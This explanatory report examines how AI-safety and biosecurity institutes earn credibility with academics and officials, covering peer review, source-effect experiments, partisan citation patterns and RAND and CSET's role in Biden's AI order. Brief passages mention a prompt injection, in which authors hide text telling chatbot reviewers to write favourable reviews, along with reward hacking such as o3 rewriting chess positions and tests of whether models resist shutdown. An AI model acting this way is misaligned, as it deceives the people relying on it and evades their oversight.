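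Preprints are also normal throughout machine learning. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Publishing preprints therefore does little to make an institute seem unscholarly to computer scientists, though it may have that effect on virologists.

Peer review, which these authors skip, is often poor. Computer scientists have to review dense papers without pay, and according to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. It has also banned authors from hiding text in their papers that instructs a chatbot to write a favourable review.

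Reviewers may also share their industry's blind spots. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the issue of *First Monday* that contained Ahmed's study. They argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If so, critics of AI safety cannot treat those publications as a neutral standard.

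Forums let authors and readers argue openly within hours, which journals rarely do. The founders of the Alignment Forum, where many researchers post work on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference. They chose a forum because it seemed to allow faster and more comprehensive review.

Popular posts get a lot of scrutiny and many others get very little. In the discussion *Review AI Alignment posts*, one participant expected forum reviews to be weak on detail because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning. Some insiders think their community undervalues journals. *Against EA community received wisdom*, by a technical safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, lists the usefulness of peer review among the questions that effective altruists get wrong.

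Researchers who want to publish quickly have good reason to post a preprint before peer review, but they can also submit the same paper to a conference, so speed is a poor reason to skip review altogether.

A new alignment journal is trying to make peer review faster and better. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. *An alignment journal features and policies* proposes to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000. A reviewer might earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered within three weeks. One reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, which would tell outsiders more than acceptance alone. The founders admit that academics may see the payments as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money".

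By autumn 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting its first submissions. Its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford, according to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, and their names may reassure sceptics. Its money comes from familiar sources, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its scope is narrow. It prefers theory and will usually decline tests of a model's abilities that add no new concept. It is also unlikely for now to review work on AI governance, so most of what GovAI and CSET write would still have to be published elsewhere.

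### Which ideas entered mainstream research?

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe". Its best-known thought experiment came from Bostrom, who in 2003 described a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world, including people, to make more. Computer scientists could hardly run an experiment on this scenario, whether they found it interesting or silly.

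*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint, turned the philosophers' worries into five technical problems. These included how to prevent harmful side effects and how to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as the step that gave those worries a research agenda. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley, so students could work on it under a professor whom other computer scientists already respected.

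The prediction of reward hacking has held up well. Summerfield and colleagues have doubts about scheming, but they accept that a large literature documents reward hacking. In one experiment they discuss, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Bostrom's further claim, that a badly specified goal could lead to the end of humanity, is still supported only by argument.

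Roytburg and Miller measured how much safety research has entered peer-reviewed conferences. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for work on AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms such as biased hiring software. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. About 3.4% of all the papers therefore covered safety, although many of these must concern ordinary reliability or security rather than extinction.

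The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between groups. The division may be less sharp than that, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had done some work touching on both subjects. Still, safety researchers can pass peer review without persuading the people most sceptical of their assumptions.

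Some ideas have hardly spread among AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 of them how well they knew various concepts. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it, and includes an established statistical tool for comparison.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems pursue what people intend | 33% |
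| Markov random fields | A statistical model of how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

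The last two came from Bostrom's institute and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Coherent extrapolated volition probably spread least because nobody knows how to measure or build it. Instrumental convergence is easier to study, and researchers have begun testing whether models resist being shut down, so it may become better known. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the true shares may be higher.

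Field's respondents took the general worry about AI risk more seriously than the terminology. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Academics can evidently accept that a problem deserves research without accepting the institutes' estimate of the danger.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. When 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk field answered a similar question in February 2026, their median was 25%. The dates and wording differ, but much of the gap probably exists because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one. Responsible AI UK's *Are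 AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, though some of the others may have ranked it second.

Experts agree much more when catastrophe is defined more widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

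Academics are also applying for money to do this work. Britain's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round of alignment grants, and chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics and economics. Some applicants may care more about the money than the subject, as with interpretability. Even so, they will bring methods and doubts that the forums have lacked from their own disciplines.

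Grey literature can also gain scholarly standing without being published in a journal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a RAND report on extinction risk from AI, Field's survey and many preprints. Such citations bring the work to scientists who would never read a forum.

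## What makes officials and politicians believe a report?

Officials can rarely check a technical report themselves, so they judge it partly by who published it. In experiments, Canadian civil servants found the same text more believable when it seemed to come from a university, and Spanish local politicians acted on the same advice more often when it came from their own political side. Neither experiment involved AI or engineered viruses.

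### Credible, salient and legitimate at once

The usual starting point is a framework that David Cash and colleagues drew from cases of environmental and agricultural advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that research is more likely to affect decisions when it is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a longer account by Cash, Clark and colleagues, treats all three as judgements that an audience makes, so a state's geologists may find a groundwater study credible while farmers on the land above do not.

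A report can do very well on two of the three criteria and still fail on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant to inform, and they largely ignored it. The UN's climate panel had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries complained that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

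Cash and colleagues write that people who cannot evaluate evidence judge its credibility "by proxy", looking at how the researchers worked, which experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. A weather service can build such a record within a few seasons, but an institute that warns of an engineered pandemic some time in the next thirty years cannot, so its readers have to rely more on its methods and experts.

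Raising one of the three qualities can lower another. An institute studying how DNA suppliers should check their customers could let a ministry help choose the questions. The answers would be more useful to the ministry, but opponents could say the ministry had steered the research. If the institute kept officials away, it might spend a year on a question nobody has to decide. It could also invite DNA companies, campaigners and scientists from poorer countries, which would make the process fairer and might supply facts the institute lacked. But the meetings would take months, and some readers would trust the result less because companies had taken part.

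In southwest Nebraska, where farmers depend on a shrinking aquifer, the three qualities supported one another. Farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model, such as what would happen if the authorities capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists did the modelling and provided peer review, and technicians from the local water district measured the wells. The district's manager and the county's agricultural adviser translated between the groups and kept them talking. Both answered to local people, but the manager also answered to the state and the adviser to the university.

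Several districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s they were ready to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents. An American institute that forecast droughts for southern Africa struggled as a foreign organisation and needed local partners to make its work acceptable. The researchers chose and interpreted these cases, which therefore illustrate the framework better than they test it.

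Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, looked for practical conflicts of this kind in advice on biodiversity. Scientists who spend time with policymakers have less time for the papers their careers depend on. A simple map gets more attention than a page of caveats but often leaves out the uncertainty. Quick answers are useful, but premature ones can damage trust. An institute may miss the next problem if it only answers ministries' questions, but may never produce anything a ministry can use if it follows its own interests.

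That last conflict is probably the hardest for institutes on new technologies, because governments want them to give early warnings and also answer immediate questions. Sarkki and colleagues' sample was small, drawn from two workshops and eight interviews, and included more scientists than policymakers.

Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call the framework's concepts "hazy" in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*. Dunn and Laing (2017) object in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* that the framework mainly reflects what scientists care about. In more than 70 interviews, policymakers who dealt with urban water told them they wanted research that applied to their problem, covered it fully, arrived in time and was easy to get. They gave credibility and legitimacy much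 lower priority.

This is consistent with the complaint in Congress that the Office of Technology Assessment's reports came too late. But interviews may understate how much credibility matters, because officials may take it for granted and not mention it, or may not realise how much an author's name sways them.

### The same text under another name

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017), Carey Doberstein, a political scientist then at the University of British Columbia, measured indirectly what makes officials believe a report. He gave civil servants in British Columbia excerpts from real research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a policy that lets couples share their income to lower their tax. The excerpts came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Participants rated each one on a four-step scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible".

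Half of them saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random but didn't change the text. A difference between the two groups' average ratings is therefore a source effect, which is a change in a text's believability caused only by the name of its author or publisher.

Doberstein describes the results in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, published in Public Health Post. One excerpt, on the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage, came from the Fraser Institute, a prominent right-leaning think tank. It got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts under the institute's own name. When the University of Toronto's name replaced the institute's, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%.

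The effect also worked in the other direction, with a left-leaning think tank's name lowering a paper's rating. A paper by economists at the University of Toronto rated very highly under their own names, but when officials thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

Odds are easy to misread as percentages. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Imagine that 30% of officials had rated the Fraser text as at least somewhat credible. The odds would be 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. A rise of 300% multiplies that by four, to 1.71, and odds of 1.71 correspond to 63% of officials. A fall of 68% leaves 32% of the original odds, so if 70% had found the university paper credible, about 43% would do so under the think tank's name. In general, if *p* is the original share and *k* is the number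 that multiplies the odds:

new share = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

The starting shares of 30% and 70% are invented, and the size of the change depends on them. If 90% of officials had already believed the Fraser text, quadrupling the odds would have added only about 7 percentage points.

Across all the excerpts, officials found academics most credible, think tanks less so, and advocacy groups, such as a small-business federation and a trade union congress, least credible. In *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research*, Doberstein (2017) repeated the experiment with a larger sample in three more provinces. These were Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). The pattern held, and officials found sources that looked more ideological much less credible. An earlier conference paper, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), gives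 a total of 701 policy analysts in the four provinces.

Doberstein finds it reassuring that officials are wary of organisations whose findings always seem to match their own politics. But he thinks officials may be giving academics "a free pass", since academics have biases too and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished. On balance he considers the officials prudent, though perhaps swayed too much by the name on a report and too little by the evidence in it.

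Readers can reasonably discount a report somewhat for its source. They cannot see what an excerpt's author left out, and a think tank with a known position on the minimum wage has a reason to leave things out. The experiment cannot show how big the discount should be, because there was no independent measure of each source's reliability. But good content should limit the damage from an unpopular name, and a text by university economists lost a lot of credibility under such a name, although its content was unchanged. American physicians similarly discounted rigorous drug trials funded by companies.

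Rating an excerpt in a survey also differs from preparing advice for a minister. An official with a week to write a briefing can read the whole study, look for others and call someone who knows the field, which might weaken the source effect. But the official might also never open the report because of the name on the cover, which might strengthen the effect.

### Do politicians act on advice from the other side?

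An official can rate a report highly without acting on it, so a high rating is weak evidence of influence. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) measured whether local politicians in Spain did what a piece of research recommended.

The researchers deliberately chose an easy recommendation. An earlier experiment in 60 Spanish municipalities had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as adding photographs or information about local festivals, raised overnight stays by 9%. Editing Wikipedia is cheap, within a town hall's powers and neither left-wing nor right-wing. It also leaves a public record, so they could see which towns' pages had changed, though not who had edited them.

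The sample was 5,678 municipalities with some interest in tourism, divided at random into six groups of about 950:

- Two groups received a policy brief endorsed by a think tank. In one group the think tank shared the politics of the local government, and in the other it was on the opposite side. The think tanks were FAES on the right and Fundación Alternativas on the left.
- Two groups received a link to a newspaper article, again from a paper on the same side or the opposite side.
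- One group received the policy brief from a professor at the London School of Economics, who has no obvious place in Spanish politics. He was also one of the study's authors.
- One group received nothing.

The three versions of the brief had identical text, as did the two newspaper articles. Every email came from the same small tourism research centre, and recipients learned who was endorsing the advice only after opening it. The researchers sent reminders from May to December 2022 and hired a company to telephone the town halls. Coders who did not know which group a town belonged to then checked its Wikipedia page for the recommended changes.

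Among the towns that received nothing, 2.55% made such a change. Advice from an aligned source, whether think tank or newspaper, raised the rate by 1.67 percentage points, an increase of just over 65%. If the advice had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). Advice from the opposite side had no measurable effect. The professor's brief had a bit more than half the effect of an aligned source, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.27) or from the effect of an aligned think tank (p = 0.34). Briefs and newspaper articles worked about equally well.

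The 65% increase is small in absolute terms. In a group of 950 towns, it means that about 40 acted instead of 24. Before the results came out, 84 researchers had predicted that about 34% of the towns that heard from their own side would act, but only 4.2% did. That is probably the most sobering number in the study for institutes that count on a good report to change policy, since few recommendations will be as cheap and uncontroversial as adding a photograph to a web page.

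The politicians did not seem to avoid reading advice from the other side. Recipients opened about 38% of the emails and clicked a link in around 6%, with no clear difference between sources. The source seems to have mattered later, when people decided whether to believe the advice or act on it.

The researchers ran a follow-up survey in spring 2023 to measure belief directly. They invited about 17,000 local politicians, and 1,600 from 1,196 municipalities completed it. The survey asked about road signs that display the number of people killed in traffic accidents. A study in the journal *Science* had found that such signs increase accidents nearby, though hardly anyone expected them to do harm. Participants all read the same summary of that study, but its source was either a think tank on their own side, one on the other side, or the London School of Economics. They then said whether they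 believed it and whether they would follow its advice. The analysis covers 951 people.

The table puts the two experiments together. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Source of the advice | Towns that changed their page | Difference from no advice, percentage points | Believed the road-sign study | Would follow its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
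| None | 2.6% | | | |
| Opposite side | 2.9% | 0.3 (−1.0 to 1.6) | 50% | 34% |
| Neutral university | 3.5% | 0.9 (−0.7 to 2.6) | 70% | 48% |
| Same side | 4.2% | 1.7 (0.2 to 3.1) | 68% | 43% |

Half of the politicians who heard about the study from the other side still believed it. The share was about 20 percentage points higher when the study came from a neutral university or a think tank on their own side, although all the politicians knew that it had appeared in *Science*. The university was believed at least as often as the aligned think tanks.

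García-Hombrados and colleagues think a shared ideology may help persuade politicians to act on research as well as believe it, because the aligned sources did better than the university in the Wikipedia experiment. A mayor might find it easier to defend a policy that her own side has approved, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the aligned sources and the university could be due to chance, and removing a road sign is a different decision from editing a page. Only about one in ten of the invited politicians completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in research.

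The professor's brief also seems to have worked well in towns run by the left and hardly at all in towns run by the right. The groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, only some readers see a foreign university as neutral.

American voters behave a little like the Spanish politicians. In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen asked people online to choose between pairs of policies. When given no analysis, 43% chose the more cost-effective policy. Hearing about its cost-effectiveness from a nonpartisan organisation raised that share by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for a liberal organisation and 4 for a conservative one. The partisan organisations had less effect because people tended to ignore the one they disagreed with.

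The Canadian and Spanish results are compatible. Doberstein studied civil servants, who are supposed to serve any government and may see a partisan source as a professional risk. The Spanish experiment mostly reached mayors and councillors, who belong to parties. To persuade both groups, an institute may need a university's reputation for the civil servants and an ally in each party for the politicians. The Spanish researchers persuaded two rival think tanks to endorse the same text, which suggests that an institute can find allies on both sides when the subject is not too divisive.

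### Who cites what in Washington

Citations show which research officials and politicians, or their staff and witnesses, chose to use, whereas experiments show how people react to a text they are given. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) has the largest count of these citations. It draws on 641,894 American policy documents from 1995 to 2021 and concentrates on 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right. It matches 424,199 references in these documents to a database of scientific papers.

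Both parties cited more science over time, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite any science as right-leaning ones. That figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, so the difference in percentages may be smaller than fivefold.

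Furnas and colleagues found that after a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it made on average 196 more citations to science in the following two-year Congress. They looked at changes of control because Democrats might have more often run the committees that deal with scientific subjects.

The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once, so they could not appear on both sides. Among papers with at least two citations, 31.1% appeared in committee documents from both parties, against an expected 58.7%. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

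These differences persist even when the parties are dealing with the same subject. Furnas and colleagues paired documents with almost identical titles and still found little overlap in the research they cited. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on who gains and who loses, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited between them appeared in both documents. Even if every citation in such a pair were accurate, a legislator who read only one document would miss most of the research cited in the other. The Canadian officials who distrusted think tanks on this subject may have had good reason.

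Trust probably explains part of the gap. The researchers surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. About 44% of the Democrats completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 10% of the Republicans. Similarly, 61% of Democrats called the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy, compared with 23% of Republicans. The academic name that helped so much in British Columbia could therefore help less in a Republican office. Readers of the Academies' 2025 report on AI in the life sciences were presumably divided in the same way.

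A citation is a poor measure of influence, because an aide may add it to a decision that somebody has already made. Politicians who cite less research may not use less evidence, since they can also learn from regulators, companies and constituents. American scientists mostly vote Democratic and may study questions that Democrats ask, which would give that party more to cite. Matthew Motta, an outside scholar quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*, points out that the study's data do not cover state legislatures, where many fights over science take place.

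Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* describes Furnas and Wang's 2026 follow-up on papers that both left and right cite. Of 191,244 papers, 6.7% were cited by both sides. Nearly 70% of these shared papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55% of the papers that only one side cited. Policy documents that cited the shared papers were also cited more often.

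The papers both parties used were most common in economics, budgets, regulation and healthcare, and absent from climate governance, inequality, race and gender. Furnas suggests that both parties want tax policy to work, so they will read some of the same economists even though they want different taxes. It is unclear from the counts whether fame helps a paper reach both parties or the same qualities impress both scientists and politicians.

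### When there is no rival report

None of these studies covered reports on AI or engineered viruses. Their topics were mostly familiar, and a Canadian official who distrusted the Fraser Institute on the minimum wage could easily find another study. But an official who has days to decide whether a new AI model makes a biological attack easier may have only one usable report, from an institute she had only recently heard of.

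This could strengthen or weaken the source effect. The name may matter more because she is less able to check the content and has to judge the report by its source. But the name can only affect her judgement if she recognises it, and "GovAI" may mean nothing to her. She may also have no alternative, and so accept a source she would otherwise reject. Under time pressure, salience could then outweigh doubts about credibility, as Dunn and Laing's interviews suggest.

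Judging by the Canadian results, Georgetown's name probably makes CSET more credible to civil servants, and GovAI probably lost some credibility with them when it gave up Oxford's name. Nobody has measured either effect. Doberstein's percentages can't be used to estimate them, because the think tanks he relabelled had well-known positions on the left and right, and most institutes on AI and biology do not. The closest thing they have to a party label may be effective altruism, which featured in the political attack on RAND. An official who sees the movement as an ideology might trust a careful report less because of its donors, much as the Canadian officials marked down the economists' paper.

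The citation studies are less encouraging for these institutes. Their work is new, and the papers that both parties cite tend to be famous. Preprints, on which AI researchers rely heavily, made up less than 4% of the papers cited by only one side, both in Congress and among think tanks. That figure covers all of science, and the documents end in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a subject for most committees, so the share may well be higher now. Furnas and colleagues also left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, which many of these institutes would want to be.

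It would not be hard to test directly how much an institute's name affects officials' trust in a report. Researchers could give several hundred officials the same short paper on AI and viruses, attributed to CSET, RAND, an AI company, a university or an unknown institute. They could also prepare a second version with an obvious flaw in its methods. If officials trusted the flawed paper from a famous source more than the sound one from an unknown source, they would be relying too much on reputation.

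Until somebody does this, a cautious official can at least ask for a second opinion, preferably from an institute with different donors and with staff who trained elsewhere.

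## How does a report become policy, and what follows when people notice?

A report mostly influences policy through people who know its contents and who talk to or work for the officials making a decision. RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have been good at this. RAND researchers advised the White House on President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and CSET's founding director and one of its project leaders had both gone to work in that White House. Both institutes also took large sums from Open Philanthropy, and critics came to see the advice, the staff and the money as parts of one campaign. Much of what the critics describe happened, but the evidence that a donor's interests shaped the policy is circumstantial.

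### Five routes into government

Imagine an institute whose report recommends that AI companies tell the government when a new model fails a safety test. Its author could get the idea to officials in five ways:

- Testimony: a congressional committee invites her to a hearing, where she submits a written statement and answers questions. The House Science Committee (2023) heard Jason Matheny, RAND's president, in this way in June 2023. Anyone can read testimony afterwards.
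- Briefings: she meets officials or congressional aides privately, and they can ask things they would not ask in public. CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists briefing policymakers among the duties. Outsiders seldom learn what anyone said.
- Draft text: an official who has to write a rule asks her to suggest wording. A definition or a numerical threshold can then go from her email into the rule, if the official's superiors accept it.
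- Fellowships: a donor or nonprofit pays for her to work in a congressional office or an agency, usually for a year or two.
- Secondments: an agency borrows her from the institute. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow people from universities and think tanks for jobs that need unusual skills.

Fellowships attracted criticism first. An investigation by the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner.

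Few congressional offices can afford an AI specialist, and without fellows they would probably rely more on company lobbyists. But an office that accepts a free specialist is choosing from candidates someone else selected, and it may not notice what kinds of specialist are missing.

### How much did Open Philanthropy give?

Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET and a small part of RAND.

| Date | Recipient | $ million | Terms |
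|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | 55.0 | Five years, to launch the centre |
| January 2021 | CSET | 8.0 | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | 38.9 | General support over three years |
| October 2023 | RAND | 10.5 | At Matheny's discretion |
| 2024 | RAND | 5.0 | At Matheny's discretion |
| 2024 | RAND | 2.5 | At Matheny's discretion |
| After July 2024 | RAND | 6.0 | At Matheny's discretion |
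| May 2025 | RAND | 2.5 | At Matheny's discretion |

The CSET figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) and two Good Ventures award notices, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* (2021) and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021). The figures total $101.9 million. Press accounts usually give about $97 million for the same years, and it is unclear why the totals differ.

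After the third grant, CSET said its funding for 2019 to 2025 totalled more than $100 million, or roughly $15 million a year. It named the Hewlett Foundation and Georgetown among its other supporters, but their share must have been small. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

The list of gifts to RAND leaves out an earlier one from April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes how Matheny divided the $10.5 million between a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a research fund on emerging technology. He put the $6 million into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which does much of its work on AI. Open Philanthropy said it made one of the 2024 gifts because it admired Matheny's earlier work in intelligence research,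 at CSET and in the White House, so it was backing him as much as RAND.

Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, a larger total of $39.3 million. That averages just under $20 million a year, about 4% of RAND's $510.7 million revenue in fiscal 2024.

The money was more useful than the 4% figure suggests. According to RAND's accounts, it received $32.7 million in contributions that year, only $3.8 million of it without donor restrictions. Most of its other income pays for research on questions that clients choose, so the gifts gave Matheny a rare chance to start work on AI that no agency had ordered.

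RAND's funders are otherwise very varied. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. They include Coefficient Giving, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, but also the Charles Koch Foundation, which has long supported free-market causes. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of RAND's fiscal 2025 revenue of $469.7 million, excluding money passed on to subcontractors. RAND would have survived losing Open Philanthropy's funding, though its work on AI would have suffered. The same loss could have forced CSET to close.

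### Matheny and Buchanan

Matheny ran IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, before he founded CSET in 2019. He held several senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became president of RAND.

Critics often cite a talk Matheny gave at an effective altruism conference in 2017. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, he told the audience that government posts offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could be very influential. He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks that advise the government. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately placed people who shared his fears about AI.

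RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny considers a wide range of views essential to sound policy and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson added that RAND does not approach AI mainly as an existential threat. The talk is on record, and several people from the same circle later got influential jobs. The claim that they followed a coordinated plan is an inference from those two facts. Environmentalists and conservative lawyers also urge their young supporters to go into government, and most people would consider that normal political activity.

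Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House is the best-documented case. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny, by then in the White House, brought him in on secondment and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

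The reimbursement matters because it means taxpayers ultimately paid for his work in the White House, whereas the donor pays for a donor-funded fellowship.

The Examiner is also suspicious because CSET and Anthropic shared a backer. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of CSET's money, was a major investor in Anthropic's first large fundraising round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

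The Examiner reports no document showing that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked Buchanan for this policy. Many people who worry about the Chinese military also wanted it. The newspaper acknowledges that ties to CSET do not mean CSET's donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that only Biden and his senior aides had given him orders. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts. His reply addresses the charge that he served a donor, but not fully the milder worry that Matheny filled an important post from the institute he had founded, so one small group's assumptions may have gone unchallenged. Matheny could answer that in 2021 few people knew both AI and national security well, and that CSET employed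 many of them.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden's order, signed on 30 October 2023, covered subjects from job losses to civil rights. Section 4, its most contested part, dealt with safety. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop guidelines for testing AI, and required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

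There are three accounts of RAND's part in it:

- Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeats this in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He adds that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.
- A RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions.
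- In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. RAND could have helped without its president taking part. If a researcher answered a question with two paragraphs of suggested wording, the researcher might call the answer analysis and a reporter might call it a draft. All sides agree that RAND contributed before the order appeared, but they disagree about how much, and only the dated drafts and emails could settle that.

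Officials are entitled to ask outsiders for help, and Biden's staff decided what he signed. But unlike public testimony, RAND's advice was private, so other experts had no chance to correct it. RAND could have avoided some of the later suspicion by publishing its advice once the order was out, though officials might then have asked it for less help.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and issued a replacement three days later, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. His administration said that Biden's order had placed needless burdens on companies and threatened American technological leadership, Fortune (2025) reported. In an April 2024 paper on AI and disinformation, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.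 Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

Some of its ideas came back in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government's AI testing centre, renamed under Trump, had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. A new order followed in June, which Scientific American called a major shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the June measures with Trump's first order, which had told officials to end Biden's rules on advanced AI. The reports attribute this change mainly to alarm about Mythos, so a think tank that had recommended such testing for years probably cannot claim much of the credit.

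### The letters from Congress

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST, which was setting up an AI safety institute and planned to pay outside organisations for research. Press reports identified RAND as one of them. The members objected that NIST had not announced an open competition, and asked how it would ensure the work was scientifically sound. They complained that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts.

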